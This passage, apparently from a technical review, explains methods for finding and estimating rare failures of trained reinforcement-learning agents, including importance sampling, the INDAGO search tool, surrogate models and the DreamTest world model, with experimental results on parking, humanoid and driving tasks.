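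If the predictor overstates every failure probability by the same factor, the factor cancels out of both the draws and the weights. INDAGO's class weights distort the scores less evenly but still do little harm. If an otherwise perfect classifier had the Parking weights from the previous section, importance sampling would need 5.7 times fewer runs than random testing in this example, compared with 6.7 times fewer without them.

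Uesato and colleagues also let the tester replace the square root with another power, f(x)^α. Setting α to 0 gives random testing, and ½ is best for a perfect predictor. They suggest that a larger α may work better if the predictor overestimates failure probabilities, and a smaller one if it underestimates them. In the example, α = ¼ would reduce the gain from 6.7-fold to 3.9-fold but make the estimate depend less on the predictor.

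### How much it saved

To test the method, Uesato and colleagues first measured the true failure rates with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then repeated each kind of estimate many times and counted how often it was within a factor of three of the true rate.

On the driving task, importance sampling needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate that closely 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000, which is roughly 10 hours versus 15 days at 2.5 seconds per episode. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate by random testing would have taken more episodes than training it did.

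These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure. Ranking can find a first failure by relying on the kind the predictor detects best, but estimating the failure rate requires accounting for every common kind.

The researchers also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results gave no way to choose between those 36. With importance sampling, the researchers quickly ruled out the weak versions and picked one that was more than three times as reliable as the one picked using random testing.

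### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many campaigns, but a tester normally runs only one, and the estimate from a single campaign can be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the predictor in the parking example is right about the easy and tight layouts but gives the very tight ones a failure probability of one in a million. The very tight layouts then make up about one in 1,800 test runs. In 87% of campaigns of 1,000 runs, the agent doesn't fail on any very tight layout, and the estimate is around 0.1%, less than a third of the true rate. In most of the others, it fails on one, and that failure has a weight of 18, which raises the estimate to about 1.9%, more than five times the true rate.

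In this case the variance is 13 times that of random testing, so the tester would have been better off without the predictor. Setting α to ¼ would reduce the ratio to about 3.

The tester may also get no warning that the estimate is wrong. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove this for a case with a single random number. Suppose the number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the number is above 3 or below −2.4. The true failure rate is 0.95%. A tester who knows only about the upper region might draw numbers from a normal distribution centred on 3. About half of the runs would then fail, and the estimate would settle at 0.135%, seven times too low. Only about one draw in 30 million would fall below −2.4 and reveal the error. Until then, the results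 would agree closely, and the calculated standard error would be small.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictors covered the failures well, because vastly undersampling some failures would have made the variance extremely high. Their comparison with the true rates supports this for the agents they tested, although an estimate could miss more than half of all failures and still be within a factor of three of the true rate. But they needed millions of random episodes to know the true rates. A tester who can't run that many can judge the estimate only by the spread of the results, and Arief and colleagues show that the spread can look fine when the estimate is badly wrong.

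Uesato and colleagues' method makes such a gap less likely in two ways. Their predictor is trained on data from weaker versions of the agent, so it usually overestimates the chance of failure. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log and takes a weighted average of their outcomes. If even those are very different from the new pose, the score moves towards 0.5, so unfamiliar poses get tested instead of ignored. This doesn't help if the log contains many similar poses that earlier versions of the agent handled well and the finished agent doesn't.

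### Running random tests as well

As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing in parallel with importance sampling. If the random episodes produce several failures, the tester uses the ordinary estimate from those episodes. Otherwise, the tester uses the estimate based on the predictor. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone, however bad the predictor is. In the parking example, 1,000 random episodes would have a 92% chance of including at least one failure on a very tight layout.

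The safeguard limits the amount of simulation needed, but it can't guarantee a correct estimate for a very reliable agent. Suppose the humanoid's true failure rate is one in 15,000, but importance sampling estimates one in 110,000 because the predictor misses most of the dangerous poses. A parallel test of 15,000 random episodes would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case the tester would accept an estimate about seven times too low.

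Another option is to mix the two distributions, taking a fixed share λ of the test configurations from ordinary random draws and the rest from the predictor. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of random testing. With λ = ½, the worst case is again a factor of two, but all the runs contribute to a single estimate. Statisticians call this defensive sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often language models make mistakes on simple maths problems.

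### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The closest recent counterpart to Uesato and colleagues' method is for robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict failures. They use its scores to choose most test conditions and draw a small share uniformly at random. The network learns from runs of the current agent rather than from an old training log.

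One of their agents controls a simulated four-legged robot, which fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes on random terrain. In roughly 120,000 episodes, it would fail about 43 times on random terrain, but it failed at least 681 times on terrain chosen by the predictor. The estimate of the failure rate doesn't become proportionally more precise, however, because the failures have different weights. The method chooses terrain repeatedly during an episode, and a failure's weight is the product of the weights of these choices.

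He and colleagues also used importance sampling on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, where every trial takes up equipment and staff time. From 50 trials, they estimated that the original agent fails 11.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. The interval is still only 10.5 points wide, compared with the roughly 17 points expected from 50 random trials. But they calculated it by resampling the 50 results, so it can't account for kinds of failure that didn't occur in those trials.

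Kim and colleagues made the cross-entropy method work with only pass or fail as a signal. In each round, they make the names and numbers most often associated with wrong answers more common in the problems. For one model and problem type, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156.

The conditions were favourable. The models failed on roughly one problem in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the researchers left out combinations with too few failures to study. The failures also had a simple pattern. For one model, 82% of the failures on one type of problem came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. The savings were larger when the researchers took a majority vote over more answers to each problem, rising for example from 4-fold with four answers to 16-fold with 16. This fits the square-root formula, since voting removes occasional slips and leaves problems that the model nearly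 always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Finding a good q is harder when the tester controls more than a few parameters. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this for disturbances that occur throughout an episode, such as pushes on a balancing pendulum. A network chooses each disturbance based on the current state of the system, rather than choosing the whole sequence in advance. The paper reports more accurate estimates than random testing and earlier importance sampling methods on four test problems.

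None of these methods can give weight to a failure that never occurs in the test runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a partial check. The method makes a language model's failures more common, producing 124 failures in 1,024 outputs in one example. It then estimates the original failure rate from the same outputs in two ways, by importance sampling and by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the amount of amplification. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between them suggests that at least one is wrong.

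## Using the predictor as the fitness function of a search

A search algorithm can keep changing a promising configuration, so it may reach higher scores than any configuration in a random batch, which is all that ranking can choose from. Biagiola and Tonella built INDAGO to search this way.

Uesato and colleagues avoided this kind of maximisation because a learned predictor may give its top score to a harmless configuration. INDAGO limits the effect of such errors by running a separate short search for each test, from a new starting point. Many of these searches stop at different configurations, so one wrong score doesn't spoil all the tests.

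### The hill climber and the genetic algorithm

INDAGO's hill climber starts from a random configuration or from a failure seed, a configuration in which the agent failed during training. In each round, it makes a fixed number of copies of the current configuration and changes one parameter in each, skipping any change that would break one of the task's validity rules. It moves only if the predictor scores one of the copies higher than the current configuration. When time runs out, it proposes the configuration it has reached.

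The genetic algorithm carries the best members of its population into the next generation unchanged, and parents compete with their own offspring for the remaining places. It also occasionally replaces the worst members with random configurations or failure seeds, which keeps the population diverse.

If recombination produces an invalid child, INDAGO discards both children and continues with copies of the parents. On DonkeyCar, where most recombined roads are invalid, it tries again with other cut points up to a set number of times.

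The search uses failure seeds because the finished agent may pass an old failure only narrowly, so a well-chosen change could make it fail again. Biagiola and Tonella take seeds only from the last 70% of the training log. The hill climber has to work from a single seed, whereas the genetic algorithm starts from a population of seeds and can drop the low-scoring ones immediately.

### Choosing what to change

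The simplest mutation picks a parameter at random and changes it by a random amount. In Parking, it can turn the car by up to a full circle, shift the start by up to one unit along each axis, move the goal by up to 20 slots, or add, remove and move parked cars. In Humanoid, it changes one joint value by up to 0.03. Many of these changes barely affect the score, and about half of the rest are likely to lower it.

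INDAGO can also choose mutations by saliency, a technique that researchers developed to show which pixels matter most to an image classifier. If x₁, x₂, … are the numbers that encode a configuration, a small change δ to one of them changes the predictor's score by about

δ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

INDAGO calculates this derivative for every parameter, picks the parameter whose derivative has the largest absolute value, and changes it in the direction that raises the score. With a neural network, a single backward pass gives all 24 or 47 derivatives and takes little more time than a prediction. The method doesn't work with predictors that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees.

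The derivative describes only small changes, but INDAGO still chooses the size of its change at random, and it can be large. Some parameters can't change by a small amount, since a slot is either free or occupied. Headings of 0 and 0.99 are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the predictor's input scale. A mutation can therefore lower the score even if the derivative indicated an increase. The hill climber doesn't move to such a configuration, so the mistake wastes only one prediction.

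### One parking layout, step by step

Suppose the agent once failed with goal slot 20, heading 0, a start in the middle of the lot, and cars in slots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, but the finished agent passes with the same layout. If the score's derivative is largest for the heading, at 0.6, increasing the heading by 0.05 should raise the score by about 0.03. INDAGO happens to draw a much larger increase of 0.5, so the car faces the opposite way and has to turn around before it can park. INDAGO checks that the new layout is valid and scores it. In the genetic algorithm, it can then become a parent in the next generation. The table shows what happens if INDAGO cuts both parents after the heading and swaps the rest.

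| Configuration | Goal slot | Heading | Parked cars | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure seed | 20 | 0 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19 | (0, 0) |
| Seed after mutation | 20 | 0.5 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19 | (0, 0) |
| Second parent | 15 | 0.25 | 1, 3, 9 | (−1, 2.5) |
| First child | 20 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 9 | (−1, 2.5) |
| Second child | 15 | 0.25 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19 | (0, 0) |

Both children are valid. If the second parent had goal slot 13, the second child would have a car in its goal slot, and INDAGO would discard the first child too. (The example is adapted from one by Biagiola and Tonella, whose second parent starts at a y-coordinate of 7.5. Their own rules don't allow values above 5, so INDAGO would reject that crossover.)

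Recombination doesn't always make a layout harder. The first child no longer has a car in slot 19, beside the goal, so it may be easier than the mutated seed. If it is, the genetic algorithm relies on the predictor to give it a lower score.

### How many failures each method found

Biagiola and Tonella tested eight versions of INDAGO, one for each combination of the two algorithms, the two kinds of starting point and the two kinds of mutation. They compared them with random testing and with ranking, which used the same classifier and had the same time per test. They had each method propose 100 tests per task and repeated everything ten times.

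Parking needed 10,000 validation runs. Humanoid and DonkeyCar needed 100,000 each because every test there took ten runs. A test in those two counted as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of its runs. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 tests.

| Method | Start | Mutation | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
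| Ranking | – | – | 13 | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Hill climbing | random | random | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Hill climbing | random | saliency | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Hill climbing | failure seed | random | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Hill climbing | failure seed | saliency | 13 | 3 | 11 | 9.0 |
| Genetic | random | random | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Genetic | random | saliency | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Genetic | failure seeds | random | 11 | 2 | 22 | 11.7 |
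| Genetic | failure seeds | saliency | 27 | 4 | 42 | 24.3 |

The genetic search with failure seeds and saliency found the most failures on Parking and DonkeyCar and tied for the most on Humanoid. On Parking, where each test would take 5 seconds of search and a 40-second run, it would find a failure about every 3 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for ranking and 67 minutes for random testing. On DonkeyCar, where each test would take 30 seconds of search and ten 30-second runs, it would find one about every 13 minutes, compared with almost two hours for ranking and more than eight hours for random testing.

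Humanoid remained difficult for every method, even though its classifier had by far the best precision on held-out episodes. One reason for the low numbers is the counting rule, which requires more than five falls in ten runs. A starting pose that makes the robot fall 30% of the time has only a 5% chance of meeting that threshold. The rule screens out flukes but also leaves out many situations a robot's owner would want to know about. Xu and colleagues ran each proposed test only once, which may partly explain why ranking found so many more Humanoid failures in their experiments.

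Bartlett and colleagues later re-ran the seeded genetic search with saliency 50 times and found a median of 14.5 failures per run on Parking and 2 on Humanoid. They don't give the number of tests per run, but two versions of their own tool found a median of 50 failures on DonkeyCar with hardly any variation, which suggests that each run had about 50 tests. If so, the failure rates were 29% and 4%, very close to the original 27% and 4%.

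These results come from one agent and one classifier per task, so they can't show how INDAGO would perform on another agent trained for the same task. The ten repetitions only show how much randomness in the search affects the counts.

### Where the 50% comes from

The abstract's main claim is that INDAGO finds 50% more failures than ranking, the state of the art at the time. This figure is for hill climbing with failure seeds and saliency, which Biagiola and Tonella consider the best version because its failures were more varied than those of the genetic algorithm.

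That version found an average of 9 failures per 100 tests over the three tasks, and ranking found about 6. With the unrounded average for ranking, 6.3, the gain would be 42%. In total, the hill climber found 27 failures and ranking found 19. Six of the eight extra failures came from DonkeyCar, two from Humanoid and none from Parking. The gain therefore varies widely between tasks, and the Humanoid counts of 3 and 1 are too small to give a reliable percentage.

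The best version of INDAGO, a genetic search with seeds and saliency, found almost four times as many failures as ranking, so the 50% figure is far too low for a tester who cares only about the number of failures.

However, most of the gain seems to come from the seeds. All four versions that started from random configurations found fewer failures on average than ranking. All four did worse on Parking, and only one did slightly better on DonkeyCar. Random starts led to a clear improvement over ranking only on Humanoid, where hill climbing with saliency found 4 failures and ranking found 1. So when neither method used old failures, searching for a high score was usually no better than drawing many configurations and picking the best. The hill climber may have got stuck at low peaks, or its higher scores may not have meant more real failures, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

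Failure seeds significantly increased the number of failures in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. In seeded searches, saliency raised the average number of failures from 3.7 to 9 for hill climbing and from 11.7 to 24.3 for the genetic algorithm. The counts for random starts don't support Biagiola and Tonella's description of saliency as better almost everywhere. In these searches, both algorithms found slightly fewer failures on DonkeyCar with saliency than without it, and the genetic algorithm's average was the same either way.

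The experiment ranked candidates without using the failure seeds. A fairer comparison would use ranking to select from the seeds and slightly changed copies of them, which would show how much the search itself adds.

### Replaying the old failures

Biagiola and Tonella did compare INDAGO with replaying the old failures, which requires no predictor.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
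| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Hill climbing with seeds and saliency | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search with seeds and saliency | 27 | 4 | 42 |

On Parking, replay found significantly more failures than either search. This is surprisingly bad for the hill climber, which started from the same kind of configurations. If about 31% of its seeds still made the agent fail, it could have found 31 failures by proposing them unchanged. After it modified them to raise their scores, only 13% caused a failure, so following the predictor's scores must have moved it from some real failures to layouts that the agent could handle. With random mutation instead of saliency, 5% of the final layouts caused a failure.

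The genetic search came close to replay on Parking and found three times as many failures on DonkeyCar. Its advantage over the hill climber may come from being able to choose among many seeds. But both algorithms can propose a seed unchanged. If a seed has the highest score in the population, the genetic algorithm carries it into the next generation and can return it at the end. So some of the 42 DonkeyCar failures may be old ones that the predictor correctly picked out. Xu and colleagues later found that seeded searches on this task used much of their budget on known failures.

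Replay also runs out of tests, while a search can keep proposing new configurations. The Parking log contains 206 failures after the first 30%, so replaying all of them would produce about 64 failures at the same success rate. Replaying the 194 on DonkeyCar would produce about 25. Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both methods, since the failures they found by searching differed somewhat from the replayed ones. Replay is the natural method to try first because it needs no setup and a hundred runs are enough to show whether old failures are still informative.

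### When the old failures no longer work

If replay finds almost nothing, the seeds probably won't help a search much either. To test INDAGO in this case, Biagiola and Tonella used the agents they had trained on easier versions of the three tasks. They started the hill climber from random configurations, used saliency to choose the mutations, and tried both the classifier and the regressor, which estimates how close the agent came to failing.

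| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replaying training failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hill climbing with the classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hill climbing with the regressor | 3 | 12 | 10 |

With the regressor, the search found significantly more failures than replay on all three tasks, including 12 times as many on Humanoid and 5 times as many on DonkeyCar. So a training log can be useful even if the agent no longer fails in most of the situations where it failed during training.

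The classifier also beat random testing and replay on Parking, despite having only 17 failures to learn from. On DonkeyCar, it found 3 failures, which was not significantly more than the 2 that replay found.

This experiment shows that a regressor can guide a search to failures without seeds, but it didn't include ranking. A tester might have found as many failures in Parking and DonkeyCar by drawing random configurations and running those with the worst regressor scores. This is plausible because, in the main experiment, ranking did better on average than every search that started from random configurations.

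### Why the tasks favour different methods

Biagiola and Tonella explain the differences between the tasks by the kinds of parameters and rules they involve.

Parking configurations consist mostly of discrete choices, such as which slots are occupied, and have few constraints. A program can generate many valid layouts in the 5 seconds allowed, and some of them are likely to have high scores. Ranking therefore does well without any search.

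Valid poses for Humanoid are just as easy to sample, but each has 47 continuous values. Suppose the predictor's score depended only on the sum of these values' deviations from the reference pose, each between −0.03 and 0.03. The largest possible sum is 1.41. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel out in a random pose, so the best of 10,000 random poses would reach only about 0.45, and the best of a million about 0.56. A hill climber can push one value after another to its limit and get much closer to 1.41.

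A real predictor isn't this simple, but the example shows why random draws rarely reach the highest scores when many small effects have to add up. The extra score is useful only if the predictor is right about such unusual poses. The evidence for an advantage on Humanoid is also weak. The difference was only two or three failures per 100 tests, and Xu and colleagues later found that ranking with a single classifier worked about as well as either search.

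DonkeyCar roads also have many discrete parameters, but they must satisfy much stricter rules. Generating a road from scratch means getting all 12 elements right at once, while a mutation changes one element of a valid road. Even so, mutations often produce invalid roads. For example, a curve that is three units long and turns 15.2 degrees per unit turns 45.6 degrees in total. INDAGO may lengthen or shorten it by 1 to 20 units, but adding nine or more makes it turn more than the permitted 170 degrees, and removing three or more leaves no curve. Only 10 of the 40 possible changes keep this curve within the rules, and some of those may make the road cross itself elsewhere.

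According to Biagiola and Tonella, the search does better on DonkeyCar because modifying valid roads uses the time more efficiently than generating new ones. This is probably only part of the explanation, because hill climbing from a random valid road also modifies valid roads but found only 2 or 3 failures, compared with 5 for ranking. The large gains appeared only when the searches started from roads where the agent had failed before.

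The rules may also help the search, because some of them, such as the minimum number of curves, are meant to keep the roads challenging. Biagiola and Tonella repeated the DonkeyCar experiment without these rules, using ranking and the four searches that start from random roads. None of the methods found more failures, and the two searches with random mutation found significantly fewer, with hill climbing dropping from 3 to 1 and the genetic algorithm from 6 to 3. Without the rules, the search has more roads to choose from, but many of the additional ones are easy.

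The time needed to generate a valid configuration is therefore worth measuring first when testing a new agent. If generation is fast, ranking is a strong and simple baseline. A seeded search is more useful when generation is slow and the log contains failures that the finished agent still repeats.

### Checking that the failures are avoidable

A search for the hardest configurations could produce impossible ones, since a parking layout can satisfy all the validity rules and still leave no room to manoeuvre. Biagiola and Tonella trained the agents further on every failing configuration from every method and repetition, and the agents learned to complete them all.

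This is good evidence that the failures were avoidable, because a successful run proves that a suitable sequence of actions exists. It is also stronger evidence than a person's judgment of the layouts, which would be hard to make for 47 joint positions and velocities. However, if an agent had still failed after more training, the configuration might have been impossible, or the agent might have needed more practice.

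The recorded failures look like ordinary mistakes. In one Parking episode, the car hit a vehicle next to its goal slot, and in another it ran out of time before getting into the slot at the right angle. One humanoid sank steadily and fell after just over 70 time steps. Another began to fall at around step 120, recovered, and fell at about step 200. On DonkeyCar, one car left the road in the last bend and another had trouble with a sharp left bend near the start.

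The extra training suggests that a developer could also add the failures to the agent's training to remove the weaknesses they reveal. But Biagiola and Tonella used the extra training only to check that the tasks were solvable. They give no figures on whether the retrained agents still passed the configurations they had handled before, and an agent that trains only on its old failures can get worse at everything else.

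## Other kinds of predictor, including models that imagine the episode

INDAGO's searches rely on a classifier that is usually wrong when it predicts a failure in Parking or DonkeyCar. The same searches might find more failures with a more accurate predictor. Some researchers have kept the configuration as the only input and replaced the neural network with another type of model. Others have also used the step-by-step records of the training episodes, which INDAGO's classifier does not use.

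### Models that see only the configuration

Engineers have long fitted simple mathematical functions to the results of computationally demanding simulations. Xu and colleagues tried three kinds as failure predictors on their training logs for Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar. They took all three from SAMOTA, a tool for testing automated driving systems. The thesis *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* presents SAMOTA as a way to run fewer simulations.

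A polynomial model takes products of the parameters as extra inputs and gives each product a weight. With 24 parameters, there are 300 products of two (counting squares) and 2,600 products of three. In Parking, the product of two occupancy values is 1 only if both slots hold a car, so the model can learn that two cars together are more dangerous than either alone.

A radial-basis-function network places bumps in the space of configurations and adds them up:

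f(e) = Σ wⱼ exp(−γ‖e − cⱼ‖²)

Each bump is highest at its centre cⱼ, and γ sets how quickly it fades with distance. The weights wⱼ can be positive or negative, so a bump can raise or lower the predicted risk around its centre. After tuning, Xu and colleagues used 25 bumps for Parking and 200 for each of the other tasks.

Kriging estimates the outcome for a new configuration from the recorded outcomes of other configurations, giving more weight to similar ones. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which is probably why Xu and colleagues used only 2,000 or 3,000 episodes from each log.

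The table shows how well each model ranked failures of the finished agent above passes, measured by AUPRC.

| Task | Random ranking | INDAGO-type classifier | Polynomial | Kriging | Radial-basis network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.304 | 0.247 | 0.236 |

The polynomial model did better than the neural network on Humanoid and DonkeyCar. The neural network did best on Parking, but the differences were small compared with the variation in scores between data splits. Kriging and the radial-basis network are at a disadvantage on Parking because they rely on distances between layouts, and an extra parked car changes the distance by about the same amount whether the car is beside the goal slot or at the far end of the lot.

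Searches that used a model with a better AUPRC didn't always find more failures. On DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues used each type of model to rank random roads, averaging the scores of ten copies. Ranking with the polynomial model found 5.4 new failures per 50 tests, fewer than with the radial-basis network (6.8), Kriging (6.7) or the classifier (6.4). On Parking, the genetic algorithm found 11.2 new failures with the classifier but at most 1.5 with any of the three older models, and none in ten runs with the radial-basis network.

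No type of model is best on every task. Xu and colleagues report that Bartlett, Liem and Panichella reached the same conclusion in a May 2026 preprint comparing five configuration-only models on these three tasks.

### Four student projects on Parking

Four bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tried other replacements for INDAGO's classifier in 2025. They all worked on Parking, reused Biagiola and Tonella's training log and genetic algorithm, and ran the search 50 times with 50 proposed tests per run.

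Ramai used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Montero González used a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. This discourages the network from fitting a few failures too closely.

Braszczyński encoded each parking lot as a 4 by 10 image, with separate layers for the parked cars, the goal slot and the car's starting position. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters. One filter can learn that a parked car next to the goal is dangerous and apply this anywhere in the lot, whereas INDAGO's classifier has to learn it from a goal number and 20 separate occupancy values.

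*Surrogate Reloaded: LSTM-Based Failure Prediction for Testing DRL Agents* (Van den Wildenberg, 2025) uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps.

The table gives their results. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pass, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Source | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Failures per 50 tests |
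|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDAGO's classifier | Ramai | 10% | 42% | 0.69 | 15.0 |
| XGBoost | Ramai | 44% | 53% | 0.82 | 17.7 |
| Bayesian network | Montero González | 19% | 31% | 0.70 | 19.1 |
| Convolutional network | Braszczyński | 12% | 51% | 0.71 | 25.8 |
| Recurrent network | Van den Wildenberg | 12% | 29% | 0.65 | 17.3 |

XGBoost was by far the best at classifying held-out episodes but added fewer than three failures to the baseline. The convolutional network classified hardly better than INDAGO's network but added almost eleven. One possible reason is that the scores from XGBoost's decision trees change in steps, so most small changes to a layout leave the score unchanged and give the search little guidance.

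Braszczyński noticed the same mismatch when choosing between versions of the convolutional network. He took eight versions that did well on standard measures and ran 50 proposed tests with each. The version with the best F1-score, 0.29, found failures in 21% of its tests, while one with a score of 0.17 found them in 62%.

He then picked five more versions whose loss on held-out data stayed close to their loss on training data, a sign that the network hadn't memorised its examples. These found failures in 48% of their tests on average. He gives the average for the first eight as 29%, which would make the new selection rule 65% better, but the eight rates in his table average 35%, so the improvement is nearer 40%. The individual rates are noisy, with only 50 tests per version. The final network had the same layers as the 62% version and averaged 52% over 50 runs.

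There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. They come from student projects on a single agent, and the students tuned their own models much more thoroughly than Biagiola and Tonella had tuned the classifier, as Ramai acknowledges. Van den Wildenberg tried five recurrent networks in the search but reports just one, the only one that found significantly more failures than the baseline.

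The counts also appear to include old failures that the search found again. When Biagiola and Tonella replayed training failures on Parking, 31% still failed, which would be 15.5 failures in 50 tests. INDAGO's classifier did no better than that in these experiments, and XGBoost and the recurrent network did only slightly better. Only the convolutional network did much better than replay, and its advantage has a plausible explanation, so its result is the one most worth repeating on another agent.

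### Learning from whole episodes

A training log can contain every observation and action of every episode, but a failure predictor trained only on configurations and outcomes has no information about how a failure came about.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which predicts faults from whole episodes instead of configurations. A genetic algorithm evolves sequences of states and actions, and a classifier trained on earlier episodes directs it towards sequences likely to contain a fault. To make the sequences easier to learn from, STARLA groups two states if, for each action, the agent's estimates of future reward fall in the same bucket. With buckets of width 5, a state with estimates of 12 and 7 belongs with one that has 14 and 9. STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing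 with the same number of episodes, but only on two simple benchmarks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It also requires an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it can't test one that sets a steering angle freely. Zolfagharian (2024) pairs STARLA with SMARLA, which monitors an agent's safety while it is running.

Van den Wildenberg also trained his recurrent network on episodes, but to score new configurations. He described each time step with the same 24 numbers used for the initial layout, updating the car's position and heading as it moved. The network could then learn how an episode develops before a crash.

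During the search, however, the network has to produce a score before the car has moved, so it gets only the first step. He tried training on the first 2, 8 and 32 steps. Of the 15 best networks, 11 had trained on two steps and none on 32. He suggests that networks trained on longer sequences learned to rely on signs of trouble that appear late in an episode and are missing when the network has to make a prediction.

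A world model is a learned model that predicts an episode one step at a time, so it can supply the missing steps.

### How DreamTest imagines an episode

DreamTest (Xu et al., 2026) adapts a recurrent state-space model, a type of world model. Other researchers had used such models to train agents on imagined experience instead of real episodes. Xu and colleagues believe they are the first to use one as a failure predictor for testing a trained agent.

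The model's state has two parts. The first, h, is a memory of the episode so far, which the model computes without any randomness. The second, z, is a list of numbers that it draws at random at each step. It stands for whatever the memory leaves uncertain, so the same configuration can lead to different imagined episodes. An imagined Parking episode unfolds as follows:

1. A small network turns the configuration into the starting memory h₀, and the model draws z₀ from a distribution that depends on h₀.
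2. From the current h and z, the model predicts the agent's next throttle and steering commands.
3. It computes the new memory from the old h and z, the predicted action and an encoded copy of the configuration.
4. It draws a new z and predicts how likely the episode is to end at this step, and how likely it is to be a failure if it does.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a maximum length.

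The starting network is necessary because earlier models of this type began from observations of an episode in progress, and a candidate test has none yet. Supplying the configuration again at every step helps on DonkeyCar, where the shape of a distant bend matters only once the car reaches it.

The model imagines the episode without running the simulator or the agent. It predicts the agent's actions by imitating those in the log, which come from the agent while it was still learning, so the finished agent may act differently. A tester could let the real agent choose the actions instead, which Xu and colleagues plan to try, but the agent would then need realistic observations at every step, which for DonkeyCar means camera images.

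### From imagined episodes to a score

The model gives two numbers at each step t of an imagined episode. One is d̂ₜ, the probability that the episode ends at that step if it has lasted that long. The other is the failure prediction, ŷₜ. The probability that the episode is still going after step t is

Sₜ = (1 − d̂₁)(1 − d̂₂) … (1 − d̂ₜ), with S₀ = 1

The probability that it ends exactly at step t is therefore Sₜ₋₁ d̂ₜ. DreamTest multiplies each failure prediction by this probability and adds up the results:

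score of one imagined episode = Σ Sₜ₋₁ d̂ₜ ŷₜ

If some probability is left over when the imagined episode stops, DreamTest adds it to the last step so that the weights sum to 1. It imagines several episodes for each configuration and averages their scores.

Suppose an imagined car passes very close to a parked vehicle at step 2 and then parks at step 3.

| Step | Chance of ending if reached | Weight | Failure prediction | Contribution |
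|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 0.9 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.90 | the remaining 0.855 | 0.2 | 0.171 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.262 |

The failure prediction is high at step 2 because the car's position resembles positions where other episodes ended in a crash. But this episode probably doesn't end there, so the near miss adds little to the score. A rule that used the highest failure prediction as the score would give this episode 0.9.

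In a second imagined episode from the same layout, the car turns slightly later and hits the parked vehicle. The chance of ending at step 2 is now 0.8, which gives that step a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and leaves 0.19 for step 3. If the failure prediction is 0.9 at both steps, the score is 0.005 + 0.684 + 0.171 = 0.86. The average for the layout is 0.56, which the search uses as it would use a score from INDAGO's classifier.

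### Training the world model

The training program runs the model through each recorded episode and compares its predictions with the log. The total loss is

L = L_obs + L_reward + L_action + L_done + w L_fail + L_KL + L_overshoot

The first three terms are squared errors in the predicted observation, reward and action. The next two are cross-entropy losses for whether the episode ended and whether it failed, and w sets the importance of failures. The score does not use the predicted observations and rewards directly, but learning to predict them forces the model to track what is happening in the episode.

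The failure loss applies only to the last step. A car that will crash at step 80 may be driving safely at step 10, so labelling step 10 as a failure would train the model to classify safe driving as dangerous.

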